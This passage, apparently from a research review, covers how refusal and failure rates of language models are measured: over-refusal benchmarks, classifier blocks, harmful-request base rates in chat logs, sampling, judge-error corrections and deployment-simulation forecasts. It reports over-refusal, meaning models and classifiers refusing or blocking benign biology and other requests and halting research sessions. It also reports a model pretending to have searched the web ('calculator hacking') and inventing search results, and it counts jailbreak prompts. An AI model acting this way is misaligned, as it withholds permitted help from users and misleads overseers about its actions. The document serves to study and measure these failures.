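Some of the refusals may be reasonable, because human annotators accepted a test prompt if a model could answer it safely given enough context, but the model receives the prompt without that context. The results also depend on how partial answers are scored. When the judge had to label each response as either compliance or refusal, DeepSeek-R1 refused about 12.5% of the test prompts. Zhang and colleagues also used a scale with a middle category for safe partial answers, which they counted as acceptable. On that scale, DeepSeek-R1 failed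 on 0.3% of the prompts.

Searching responses for stock refusal phrases, a common way to score them, can overcount or undercount refusals. Jordan compared this method with the verdicts of the judge models. Across all the suites, the phrase search gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, against 20.9% from the judges, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Claude Opus 5, which words its refusals more conversationally, the phrase search gave 7.0% and the judges 11.5%.

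Suites also become easier over time. The six models that Jordan tested refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of XSTest's safe prompts, which leaves little room to tell them apart. On the newer FalseReject, the range was 15.2% to 45.2%. A developer can therefore report almost no over-refusal or a serious amount of it, depending on the age of the suite.

### Refusals by the model and by a classifier

A refusal can come from the model or from the provider's classifiers, separate automated systems that screen requests and replies and can block them. Jordan sent 7,664 prompts from ten public suites once to each of six models and recorded the two kinds of refusal separately. The table gives results for five of the suites whose prompts the developers had labelled harmless. Opus 5 was the only model with a substantial rate of classifier blocks.

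| Suite and number of prompts | Haiku 4.5 refused | GPT-5.6 Sol refused | Opus 5 refused | Classifier blocked request to Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest (250) | 1.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| PHTest (2,027) | 5.7% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 3.3% |
| EVOREFUSE (582) | 11.9% | 5.7% | 2.2% | 10.1% |
| OR-Bench-Hard (1,319) | 32.8% | 9.9% | 6.2% | 17.4% |
| FalseReject (1,187) | 45.2% | 26.3% | 15.7% | 13.0% |

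On OR-Bench-Hard, someone using Opus 5 would have received no answer to 23.6% of the prompts, and the classifier caused nearly three-quarters of those failures. When blocks are included, Opus 5 leaves more prompts unanswered than GPT-5.6 Sol, although it refuses less often when only the models' written text is scored. Opus 5's rate would still be higher if all 146 blocks that Jordan recorded for GPT-5.6 Sol, across every suite, had occurred on OR-Bench-Hard.

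Leaving out the classifier's blocks also distorts results on harmful prompts. Opus 5 wrote refusals to 59.7% of the HarmBench prompts in the pool, compared with 98.4% for Haiku 4.5, which makes Opus 5 look far more permissive. But the classifier stopped another 34.6% of the HarmBench prompts sent to Opus 5, so about 94% went unanswered in total.

Across all 5,914 harmless prompts, the classifier blocked 517 and Opus 5 refused about 320 more, for a combined rate of 14%. Weighting the eight harmless suites equally lowers the rate to 10%, but neither average reflects how often people send such requests.

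Whether a model refuses a prompt depends heavily on the kind of help the prompt asks for. Most of the refused prompts asked for something usable, such as instructions, code or a message to send. Jordan rewrote 265 such prompts, which a model had sometimes refused and sometimes answered, to ask for an explanation of the same topic. The models never refused 263 of the rewritten prompts in four new attempts at each. Two suites on the same sensitive topics could therefore give very different refusal rates if one mostly contains requests for explanations and the other mostly contains requests for instructions.

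### When more refusals mean worse judgement

A high refusal rate on sensitive topics may only mean that a model can't tell dangerous requests from safe ones, though many people treat it as a sign of caution. Weidener and colleagues tested this in May 2026 with 47 sets of three protein-design prompts. The prompts in each set describe the same kind of task for different proteins: a human protein with no biosecurity concern (benign), a protein from a dangerous pathogen (borderline), and a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms (dual-use). The researchers sent every prompt five times to each of 19 models.

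They then subtracted each model's refusal rate on benign prompts from its rate on dual-use prompts. This difference, Youden's *J*, equals sensitivity + specificity − 1. It is 1 for a model that refuses every dual-use prompt and no benign ones, and 0 for a model that refuses both equally often.

| Model | Benign prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | All prompts refused | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
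| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 90.9% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% | 75.0% | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 0.13 |

Kimi K2.6 refused more often than any other model but barely distinguished between the groups. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by overall refusal rate and first by *J*. The overall refusal rate rose by 16 percentage points from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.7. This doesn't show an improvement in safety, because Opus 4.5 already refused every dual-use prompt, and 21 of the 23 prompts that only Opus 4.7 usually refused were benign.

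*J* also has a weakness, because the dual-use prompts describe legitimate research and a developer might want its model to answer them. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 prompts with openly harmful aims and no research justification. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96% of these, and using them in place of the dual-use prompts raises its *J* from 0.13 to 0.92. The choice between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.5 therefore depends partly on how a developer wants its model to treat legitimate work on dangerous organisms. Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 score poorly with either set of prompts because their main fault is refusing benign requests.

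### Refusal rates on production traffic

Production refusal rates are usually much lower than these. The best-documented ones are for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newest version flagged 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. This was a shadow deployment, in which the system processed real traffic without acting on it. The paper compares this figure with the original system's 0.38% refusal rate on production traffic, taken from a 2025 paper.

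Both figures are percentages of all traffic, including any harmful requests. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a shorter account of the same work, instead describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on "harmless queries" and the 0.38% as an increase in refusals of such queries. If the model would have refused some of the blocked requests anyway, the classifiers increase refusals by less than the share they block.

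Anthropic reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the new design may account for only part of it. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older two-classifier design refused 0.073% of production traffic, and the newest system's rate is only about a third lower than that. Most of the fall from 0.38% probably has other causes, such as a different blocking threshold, better training data or a change in what users were asking.

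In the same experiments, refusal rates differed between two collections of ordinary conversations. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of the older design and one newer design so that each would refuse 0.1% of the public chats in WildChat. On production traffic, the older design refused 0.073%, nearly twice the newer design's 0.038%.

The 17.4% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts that a classifier blocked for Opus 5 is about 350 times the 0.05%, but the two figures come from classifiers that guard different models and may cover different harms, so the choice of prompts may not account for the whole gap. *PGuard* (2026) allows a fairer comparison because it tests the same versions of a guardrail, a classifier that checks a model's inputs and outputs, on both test suites and real traffic. Depending on the version, the guardrail wrongly flagged between 6% and 15% of queries, averaged over XSTest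 and OR-Bench, and between 3.7% and 5.1% of real text queries known to be benign.

The suites overstated that guardrail's over-refusal on text by a factor of about four at most. But its versions flagged only 0.1% to 0.6% of benign queries in multimodal traffic, which can include images as well as text. The ratio between over-refusal rates in a suite and in production can change about tenfold or more depending on which production traffic the researchers sample.

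### Why a refusal rate isn't quite a false-positive rate

A false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that a classifier blocks. The 0.05% also includes any harmful requests that it blocked correctly. If π is the share of traffic that is harmful, Se is the classifier's sensitivity and *F* is its false-positive rate, then the share of all traffic it blocks is

*r* = π × Se + (1 − π) × *F*

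"Harmful" here covers only the kind of harm the classifier is meant to detect. For a weapons classifier, a request for hate speech counts as harmless in this formula, because the classifier should let it through and leave the response to the model.

The table applies the formula to the 0.05% rate (50 blocks per 100,000 queries) and assumes 90% sensitivity. The shares of harmful requests are invented.

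| Harmful requests per 100,000 | Correct blocks | Mistaken blocks | False-positive rate | Share of blocks that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 49.1 | 0.049% | 98% |
| 10 | 9 | 41 | 0.041% | 82% |
| 50 | 45 | 5 | 0.005% | 10% |

With one harmful request in 100,000, the refusal rate and the false-positive rate are nearly identical. With 50 in 100,000, harmful requests are still rare, but the refusal rate is ten times the false-positive rate. The two rates are therefore close only when harmful requests are rare compared with the refusal rate. That condition plausibly holds for weapons capable of mass casualties, which few people ask a chatbot to help them build.

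The refusal rate limits how high the false-positive rate can be, even if we don't know how many requests are harmful. Mistaken blocks can't outnumber all blocks, so the false-positive rate *F* is at most *r* ÷ (1 − π), where *r* is the refusal rate and π is the share of requests that are harmful. With a refusal rate of 0.05%, *F* would be no higher than 0.0505% even if 1% of queries were harmful. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as a rate on harmless queries, which is slightly imprecise but can hardly understate the false-positive rate.

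Even at this low rate, most blocks can be wrong. In the first row of the table, the classifier blocks fewer than one harmless query in 2,000, yet 98% of the people it blocks have done nothing wrong. The same thing happens with an accurate test for a very rare disease.

More seriously, the 0.05% figure covers only one system's blocks for one class of weapons. It leaves out everything the model itself refuses, including requests about drugs, sex, violence or self-harm. On FalseReject, Opus 5 refused more requests than its classifier blocked. The total over-refusal rate in production could therefore be many times higher than 0.05%, even if that figure is accurate for the classifier.

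### High refusal rates in small groups

An average refusal rate over all users can also hide a group that can hardly use the model. If a group sends a share *g* of all queries and the overall refusal rate is *r*, the group's own rate could be as high as *r* ÷ *g*. Suppose biologists sent 0.1% of queries to a model with an overall rate of 0.05%. The classifier could be blocking half of their queries and almost none of anyone else's.

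Refusals tend to cluster. *HealMed* (2026) tested models on 400 open-ended medical questions in each of nine languages. GPT-4o refused 0.44% overall and none in English or German, but it refused 1.5% in Swahili and 2% in Zulu. Those percentages imply that 14 of its 16 refusals were in those two languages. The counts are too small to compare Swahili with Zulu, but a test in English alone would have shown no refusals.

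Weidener and colleagues found much larger differences within biology. The four Anthropic models in their study refused 10% of benign prompts about predicting a protein's structure and 84% of those about designing enzymes. All of these prompts concerned human proteins with no biosecurity flag. Two biologists who don't work with pathogens could therefore see very different refusal rates from the same model, and an average across biologists would not reflect either one's experience.

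Anthropic deliberately accepted over-refusal when it launched Claude Fable 5. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company blocked almost all biology queries at launch so that people in other fields could start using the model sooner. Blocked requests went to a less capable model, a switch Anthropic calls a fallback. In August 2026 the company retrained the classifier and reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in its tests.

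That reduction mostly concerns everyday questions, such as what a lab result means. The classifier still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research. Suppose there had been 1,000 fallbacks before the update, 880 on everyday questions and 120 on professional research. Removing 850 of the everyday ones would cut the total by 85% without removing any of the researchers' fallbacks.

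Whether the remaining blocks count as over-refusal depends on whose standard we apply. Anthropic intends to block dual-use research, so blocking a virologist's dual-use request is correct under its policy, though the virologist may see it as an obvious mistake. The company also deliberately blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely benign. These are false positives by any standard, but Anthropic considers them an acceptable tradeoff. When a blocked request falls back to another model, the user still gets an answer, so some evaluators might not count it as a refusal.

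A per-query refusal rate understates the disruption to longer jobs. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that benign requests triggered the safeguards and that some users' sessions stopped partway through a task. Weidener and colleagues make a similar point about automated research, in which a refusal at any step can end the job. If a job had ten steps and each had an independent 10% chance of refusal, about 65% of jobs would fail. Refusals within a job are probably correlated, which would lower that figure, but it could still be far above 10%.

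Refusals may also drive away the people they affect most. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, says that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of such interventions. If the most affected users left, the refusal rate in production would fall. Suppose biologists send 1% of a model's queries, and a classifier blocks half of those and 0.01% of everyone else's. The overall refusal rate is then about 0.5%. If nine in ten of the biologists switch to another model, the rate falls to about 0.06%, although the same classifier still blocks half of the remaining biologists' queries.

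## Measuring harm in real traffic

In the earlier invented example, about one in 190 requests to the deployed model was harmful. Public collections of chatbot conversations suggest a higher share, since automatic tools flag roughly 3% to 10% of the user messages in them. But these collections come from unusual groups of users, and a flagged message isn't always a harmful request. AI companies have much better data but publish little of it.

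### Public collections of conversations

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) collected chats from people who shared them in exchange for free access to ChatGPT, with no account required. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations from a free website where visitors could try and compare 25 models. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) contains about 10,000 opening messages that people sent to a demo of one of those models, Vicuna, over two weeks in spring 2023. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gathered 142,808 conversations that users of five commercial chatbots had made public through share links.

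| Collection | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | User messages that OpenAI's Moderation API flagged | 6.05% |
| WildChat | User messages that the Moderation API or a second tool, Detoxify, flagged | 10.46% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Conversations with at least one message that the Moderation API flagged | 5.4% |
| ToxicChat | Opening messages that human readers labelled toxic | 7.1% |
| ShareChat | User messages that the Moderation API flagged | 2.9% |

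How each dataset got its contributors probably explains much of the difference. WildChat's chatbot was free and needed no account, which may have attracted people who wanted to write sexual content. Such content made up 89% of the WildChat messages that the Moderation API flagged. LMSYS-Chat-1M drew people who were testing models, and Zheng and colleagues suspect that scripts submitted some of its conversations in bulk. ShareChat's users chose which conversations to publish, so they presumably left out embarrassing ones.

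The mix of requests can differ between models even on one website. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, users sent flagged messages in 3.2% of conversations with Vicuna-13B, which received nearly half of the traffic, but in 22.8% of those with the larger Vicuna-33B. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) looked only at opening messages, which users write before the model has replied. The share flagged for harassment or hate ranged from 0.20% to 7.03% across models. Whether different people use different models or people write differently for each one, an evaluator can't safely assume that one model's mix of requests applies to another.

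None of the shares in the table measures harmful requests in the sense used so far. A toxicity tool responds to words and themes, so it may flag erotica that a developer permits and pass a polite request for a phishing email. The tools also miss much of what they are meant to find. The Moderation API caught only 11.7% of the messages that Lin and colleagues' annotators labelled toxic. Relying on it would have put the share of toxic messages in ToxicChat at about 1% instead of 7.1%.

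WildChat contains real attacks, mostly copied from the internet. Zhao and colleagues counted 9,845 uses of seven popular jailbreak prompts. At most 1,297 users sent them, or 0.6% of the IP addresses in the collection. The most common prompt appeared 3,903 times but came from only 211 users, an average of about 18 times each. A few persistent users can therefore largely determine how common attacks appear to be.

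### What companies disclose

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives some of the most specific figures from a company. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.01% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The share is higher when counted by person, with about 0.15% of weekly users having conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in mid-2025, according to Yan and colleagues, so 0.15% is over a million people a week. These percentages are shares of traffic, the *p*ₖ in the earlier identity, not rates of model failure.

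Companies tend to publish cases of deliberate misuse instead of rates. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes how romance scammers used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and natural. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reports that OpenAI also banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement and to influence operations. Such cases are good evidence of what some attackers want, but a list of banned accounts doesn't give a rate of misuse without a total to compare it with. The list also leaves out any attacker the company fails to detect. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*, OpenAI uses automated systems and human reviewers, so an attacker who got past both would be missing.

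The most serious gap is still the lack of a large public collection of real attacks. Kaur describes the base rates of requests for help with weapons of mass destruction as "contested and largely unmeasured". WildChat's copied jailbreaks are a poor substitute, because a skilled attacker is unlikely to use a free service that publishes its logs. Companies have good reasons not to publish their own attack traffic, since doing so would spread working attacks and could expose private conversations. Lin and colleagues worried that attackers would search even the much milder ToxicChat for messages that get past classifiers, so they planned to make people request access.

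### Drawing a sample

An evaluator with access to the logs can estimate a model's failure rate in production by judging a random sample of its replies. Williams and colleagues did this with ChatGPT traffic, giving every eligible user message the same chance of selection. They used GPT-5 Thinking to judge the replies against 20 categories of misbehaviour. Their samples contained about 200,000 conversations for each of three models and about 700,000 for GPT-5.4.

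Samples this large are necessary because failures are rare. If the true rate is 28 per 100,000, as in the invented example, 200,000 replies will contain about 56 failures, and the 95% confidence interval will run from about 21 to 35 per 100,000. Human reviewers who read 10,000 replies would expect to find about three failures, too few for a useful estimate.

The result also depends on whether the evaluator samples messages or conversations. In its description of a dataset on ChatGPT use, OpenAI notes that sampling messages uniformly gave somewhat different results from sampling conversations and then choosing one message from each. Long conversations count for more in a sample of messages. If 1% of conversations are harmful and contain ten messages each, while the rest contain two, the harmful conversations would supply 4.8% of all messages.

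Social media companies had to measure rare violations before chatbot developers did. Facebook publishes an estimate of prevalence, the share of all content views that were of posts that broke its rules. Reviewers label a sample of views, and Facebook can sample more heavily where violations are more likely, then correct for the oversampling. Facebook also reports how many posts it acts against, but that number rises when the company gets better at finding violations. The prevalence estimate doesn't have this problem, because the sample includes posts that nobody had reported or detected.

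The same two-stage method works for chatbot replies. A classifier that takes little compute flags some of the replies, and reviewers read a larger fraction of those than of the rest. Each failure they find is weighted by the number of replies it represents. Suppose a million replies contain 280 failures, and the classifier flags 10,000 replies that include 252 of them. Reviewers with time to read 10,000 replies can read 5,000 from each group.

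| | Replies | Reviewed | Expected failures found | Replies each one represents | Expected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 5,000 | 126 | 2 | 252 |
| Not flagged | 990,000 | 5,000 | 0.14 | 198 | 28 |

The estimates average 280 failures, the true number. Their standard error, the typical distance from the truth, is about 7.6 per 100,000 replies. A uniform sample of the same size would have a standard error of 16.7, so reviewers would have to read nearly five times as many uniformly drawn replies to match the precision of the two-stage sample.

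Most of the remaining error comes from the replies that the classifier passed. In about seven samples out of eight, reviewers will find no failures among these replies and will estimate a rate of about 25 per 100,000. In most of the other samples they will find one, which counts as 198 failures and raises the estimate to about 45. In this example, reviewers would get a slightly more precise estimate by spending about three-quarters of their time on the unflagged replies, even though they find far more failures among the flagged ones.

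Lin and colleagues used a simpler version of two-stage review for part of ToxicChat. They ran 7,599 messages through an automatic scoring tool and treated the 4,668 with the lowest scores as non-toxic without reading them. In a trial, this rule had missed one of 48 toxic messages. Because the trial was so small, the true miss rate could be as high as 11%, but even that would raise ToxicChat's toxicity rate only from 7.1% to about 8%. The rule missed few toxic messages because its threshold was very cautious. A classifier that flagged only the most obvious cases would have missed many more.

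### When reviewers see only what a classifier flagged

Reviewing only flagged conversations also biases estimates of the classifier's accuracy. Epidemiologists call this verification bias. It arises when people who test positive are more likely to get the definitive examination, and researchers study only the people who got it. Kohn and colleagues give the example of pain in the lower right abdomen as a sign of appendicitis in children. All 1,366 children in one study had had their appendix removed, and children without such pain seldom have that operation. The pain appeared to have a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of only 5% because the study left out children who had neither the pain nor the surgery, some with appendicitis and many more without it.

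A correction that Begg and Greenes published in 1983 requires researchers to examine at least some of the people who tested negative. They calculate what share of the examined people have the disease, separately for positives and negatives, then apply each share to everyone with that test result. The table does this for an invented classifier that screens 100,000 requests. Reviewers check every flagged request and a random 1% of the others.

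| | Requests | Reviewed | Found harmful | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 2,000 | 800 | 800 |
| Not flagged | 98,000 | 980 | 4 | 400 |

Among the reviewed requests, the classifier caught 800 of 804 harmful ones (99.5% sensitivity) and passed 976 of 2,176 harmless ones (45% specificity). After the correction, its sensitivity is 67% and its specificity is 99%. An estimated 1.2% of requests are harmful, but counting only those the classifier caught would give 0.8%.

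The corrected figures are uncertain because they depend on only four harmful requests that reviewers found among the unflagged ones. Allowing for sampling error alone, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 44% to 88%. The correction also assumes that reviewers chose the unflagged requests at random. If they had chosen requests that someone had complained about, they would have overestimated how many unflagged requests were harmful and underestimated the sensitivity. If they had reviewed no unflagged requests, they could not have made the correction.

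Zeng and colleagues corrected a count of real messages in a similar way. They searched the English conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M for mistreatment of the model, including insults, threats and attempts to coerce it into breaking its rules. A list of word patterns and the collection's existing flags for harassment and hate together picked out 3.0% of 1.5 million user messages. A judge model then checked samples and confirmed about 40% of the messages found only by the word patterns, 35% of those found by both methods, and 8% of those with only a harassment or hate flag. Weighting these rates by the size of each group reduced the estimate from 3.0% to 0.90%.

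That adjustment corrects for false alarms but not for missed cases. Zeng and colleagues checked 29 messages that their word patterns and the moderation flags had not picked out, and found four cases of mistreatment in a broader sense. If those 29 were typical, missed cases would make up about 13% of all messages. The sample is far too small to establish that rate, but it shows that the flagged messages did not include every case. They also warn against treating their percentages as rates for ordinary deployment, since the data come from a site for testing models.

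### Errors by the judge

Whoever reviews the sampled replies will make some mistakes, and false alarms matter much more in production than on a curated set. The earlier formula for judge error shows why, with TPR as the judge's detection rate and FPR as its false-alarm rate:

measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Suppose the true failure rate is 28 per 100,000 replies, and a judge catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable replies. Per 100,000 replies, the judge will flag about 25 real failures and 100 acceptable replies. The measured rate is therefore 125 per 100,000, about 4.5 times the true rate, and four in five of the flags are wrong.

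On the invented curated set, where the true failure rate was 24.3%, the same judge would measure 22.0%, slightly too low because it misses some failures. Its false alarms greatly inflate the measured production rate. The curated rate would therefore appear to be about 175 times the production rate, when the true ratio is nearly 870.

False alarms can also hide an improvement. If the developer halved the true production rate, from 28 to 14 per 100,000, the measured rate would fall by only about 10%, from 125 to 113.

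An evaluator who knows both error rates can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

When failures are rare, the corrected rate is very sensitive to the FPR. The table shows the corrected rate for different values of the FPR, starting from the measured rate of 125 per 100,000. The true FPR is 0.10%.

| FPR used in the correction | Corrected rate per 100,000 |
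|---|---|
| 0.05% | 84 |
| 0.09% | 39 |
| 0.10% | 28 |
| 0.11% | 17 |
| 0.13% | −5 |

An error of 0.01 percentage points in the false positive rate changes the corrected rate by about 40%, and a slightly larger error can make it negative, which is impossible. The true positive rate matters much less. Using 80% instead of 90% would give a corrected rate of 32.

Few evaluators could measure the FPR precisely enough. Suppose experts ran the judge on 10,000 replies they knew were acceptable. If it raised the expected ten false alarms, they could conclude only that the FPR was between about 0.05% and 0.18%. Even with a million such replies, uncertainty in the FPR alone would leave the corrected rate between about 21 and 35 per 100,000.

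Rechecking the replies that the judge flagged is usually easier. In a sample of 200,000 replies, this judge would flag about 250. Experts who read all 250 would find about 50 real failures, and dividing by the TPR of 90% gives an estimate of 56 failures, or 28 per 100,000 replies. This method doesn't require the FPR, but it does require the TPR, which experts can learn only by looking for failures among replies that the judge passed.

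Rechecking also depends on experts agreeing about what counts as a failure. When mental health clinicians rated ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI, they agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI also warns that small differences in measurement can noticeably change the percentages it reports for such rare conversations.

The judges that Williams and colleagues used must have a lower false-positive rate than the invented judge, because false alarms count towards the measured violation rate and so can't exceed it. GPT-5.1 had 38 measured hate violations per 100,000 replies, so the judge can have wrongly flagged at most about 0.04% of acceptable replies. We can't infer from this limit how many of the 38 were real violations. Williams and colleagues validated their judges but acknowledge that the measurements may be imperfect.

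### Traffic missing from the logs

Evaluators cannot measure harm in traffic they had no chance to sample, even with better sampling or a better judge. Williams and colleagues' ChatGPT samples include only users who allow OpenAI to use their conversations to improve its models. They exclude Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, OpenAI's own employees and business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise. They also exclude the coding agent Codex and the API, through which other companies build OpenAI's models into their products. Williams and colleagues say their rates best represent the traffic that remains.

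OpenAI's usage statistics have similar gaps. *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (OpenAI, 2026) covers only the consumer plans and states that it therefore understates use at work and in education. The dataset that OpenAI sampled by message excludes deleted conversations and users who opted out of training or gave an age under 18.

These exclusions could bias a measured failure rate in either direction. People planning a crime have reasons to opt out, use a temporary chat or delete the conversation afterwards, and someone running thousands of automated attacks would probably use the API. Leaving out this traffic would make deployment look safer than it is. But much of the business traffic is probably routine work, and leaving that out could make deployment look more dangerous than it is.

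Incomplete logs can understate the failure rate by more than they can overstate it. Suppose the logs cover 70% of all replies and show 28 failures per 100,000. The overall rate would be about 20 per 100,000 if the missing 30% contained no failures, but about 104 if those replies failed ten times as often as the logged ones.

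## Forecasts from hard prompts and replayed conversations, checked against production

Developers can measure how often a model fails in real traffic only after they release it. Williams and colleagues tested two ways to forecast that rate before release. The first converts the model's failure rate on Challenging Prompts into a production rate. The second, deployment simulation, has the new model answer messages that users sent to its predecessor. The researchers compared both forecasts with the rates they measured in ChatGPT after release, which makes their paper the most direct test of whether hard-prompt results predict failure rates in deployment.

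The paper's authors all worked at OpenAI and tested their own method on the company's models and private data, so outsiders can't repeat the work. The work is more credible because the team registered its hypotheses and scoring rules in advance, reported a comparison in which their method did not perform best, and disclosed corrections that weakened their results.

### How deployment simulation works

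The method has five steps:

1. The researchers draw a uniform random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete everything after it.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in conditions as close to production as the researchers can manage.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
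4. The researchers fix the judge's instructions for every category and count the failures. The resulting rate is the forecast.
5. After release, they run the same judge on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Replay needs no conversion because the sample keeps each kind of request about as common as it was in use. In the earlier identity, replay takes the shares *p*ₖ from the old model's traffic and measures the new model's failure rates *f*ₖ on that traffic. Models also seldom recognise replayed conversations as tests. The main simplification is that the new model writes only one reply, so users never react to it. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments and saw no meaningful improvement.

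The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Eleven of the 20 failure categories concern harmful content or harmful responses to vulnerable users, and the other nine concern misaligned behaviour, such as inventing the results of a web search. The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the production rates, but their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

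The audit in the third step can find failures that a set of known hard prompts would miss. For example, GPT-5.1 introduced what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues found that auditing a simulated deployment would have revealed this before release. This is only one success, though, and the failure was fairly common. Their audit of about 700,000 conversations from GPT-5.4's production traffic found no new kind of misalignment. They assumed that the audit would catch anything that appeared at least ten times. A failure with a true rate of 0.003% would appear about 20 times on average, so it would almost always reach that threshold.

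### Hard-prompt scores beside production rates

The table compares GPT-5.1's failure rates on Challenging Prompts with its production rates. The last column divides the first rate by the second.

| Category | Failure rate on Challenging Prompts | Production failures per 100,000 turns | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 29.4% | 70.4 | 420 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 16.3% | 23.6 | 690 |
| Hate | 15.9% | 38.0 | 420 |
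| Violence | 14.5% | 11.3 | 1,300 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 8.7% | 9.4 | 930 |
| Self-harm | 7.2% | 5.5 | 1,300 |
| Sexual content | 6.6% | 53.0 | 120 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 4.1% | 19.7 | 210 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 2.0 | – |

On hard prompts, GPT-5.1 failed more than twice as often for hate as for sexual content, but in production its sexual-content failures were about 40% more common than its hate failures. Sexual content ranks seventh of the nine categories on hard prompts and second in production. The two rankings still partly agree. Harassment comes first and extremism last in both, and the rank correlation across all nine categories is about 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

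The ratios range from about 120 to 1,300, so no single factor converts one kind of rate into the other. They probably vary partly because users send some kinds of request, such as requests for sexual content, far more often than others.

A separate factor for each category wouldn't have worked either. GPT-5 failed on 11.7% of the hate prompts and on 11.4 per 100,000 turns in production, so its rate on the prompts was about 1,000 times its production rate. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 2.1% and 17.8 per 100,000, a ratio of about 120. Applying GPT-5's ratio to GPT-5.2 would have underestimated its production rate almost ninefold.

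### Converting the scores into rates

Williams and colleagues used a more flexible conversion. For each category, they fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the two rates:

log(production rate) = *a* × log(hard-prompt failure rate) + *b*

They estimated *a* and *b* from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then used GPT-5.4's hard-prompt failure rate to estimate its production failure rate. Doubling the hard-prompt rate doubles the estimate if *a* is 1 and leaves it unchanged if *a* is 0. Since zero has no logarithm, they added 0.5 to every failure count and 1 to every total.

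For hate, the published rates give a slope of about 0.16, so doubling the failure rate on hard prompts raises the estimated production rate by only 12%. GPT-5.4 failed on 5.7% of the hard hate prompts, which gave an estimated production rate of 18.6 per 100,000, compared with a measured rate of 39.0.

For sexual content, the slope is about −1. Among the three earlier models, higher failure rates on the hard prompts went with lower failure rates in production. GPT-5.4 had the highest hard-prompt failure rate so far, at 6.7%, so the formula predicted a low production rate of 53.9 per 100,000. The measured rate was 110.2, the highest of the four models. The slope for violent wrongdoing is also negative.

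A negative slope makes little sense as a lasting relationship and probably comes from fitting a line to three points. The conversion therefore failed partly because there was too little data. A developer might find a steadier relationship with many more releases and an unchanged prompt set. But developers release only a few major models a year, and they revise their hard prompts as models improve.

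### Which failures will become more common

A developer may only need to know whether a failure will become more or less common in a new model. They can predict this from hard prompts if the new model's score differs from the old one's, or from replayed conversations by comparing the two models' simulated failure rates.

Nine categories over three releases gave 27 changes to predict. In 13 of them, the production rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Williams and colleagues report that replayed conversations predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13 cases, and hard prompts did so in seven.

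Three of the six misses for hard prompts were ties. Every model scored 0.0% on the extremism prompts, so the scores could not predict a direction for any of the three releases. Counting these ties as misses is reasonable, because a developer who relied on those scores would have had no warning when the production rate rose. But a tie is a different kind of failure from predicting the wrong direction, which hard prompts did twice for violent wrongdoing and once for sexual content. Without extremism, replay was right on nine of ten changes and hard prompts on seven. Of those ten, the two methods disagreed only on the two changes in violent wrongdoing, where replay was right both times.

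Replay's success on extremism was also fragile. Its simulated rates went from 0.7 to 1.3 per 100,000 for the first release, from 1.9 to 1.3 for the second and from 0.8 to 1.3 for the third. If each simulation contained roughly 200,000 replies, the rates in each pair differ by a single violation, so one more or one fewer could have produced a tie or a wrong forecast.

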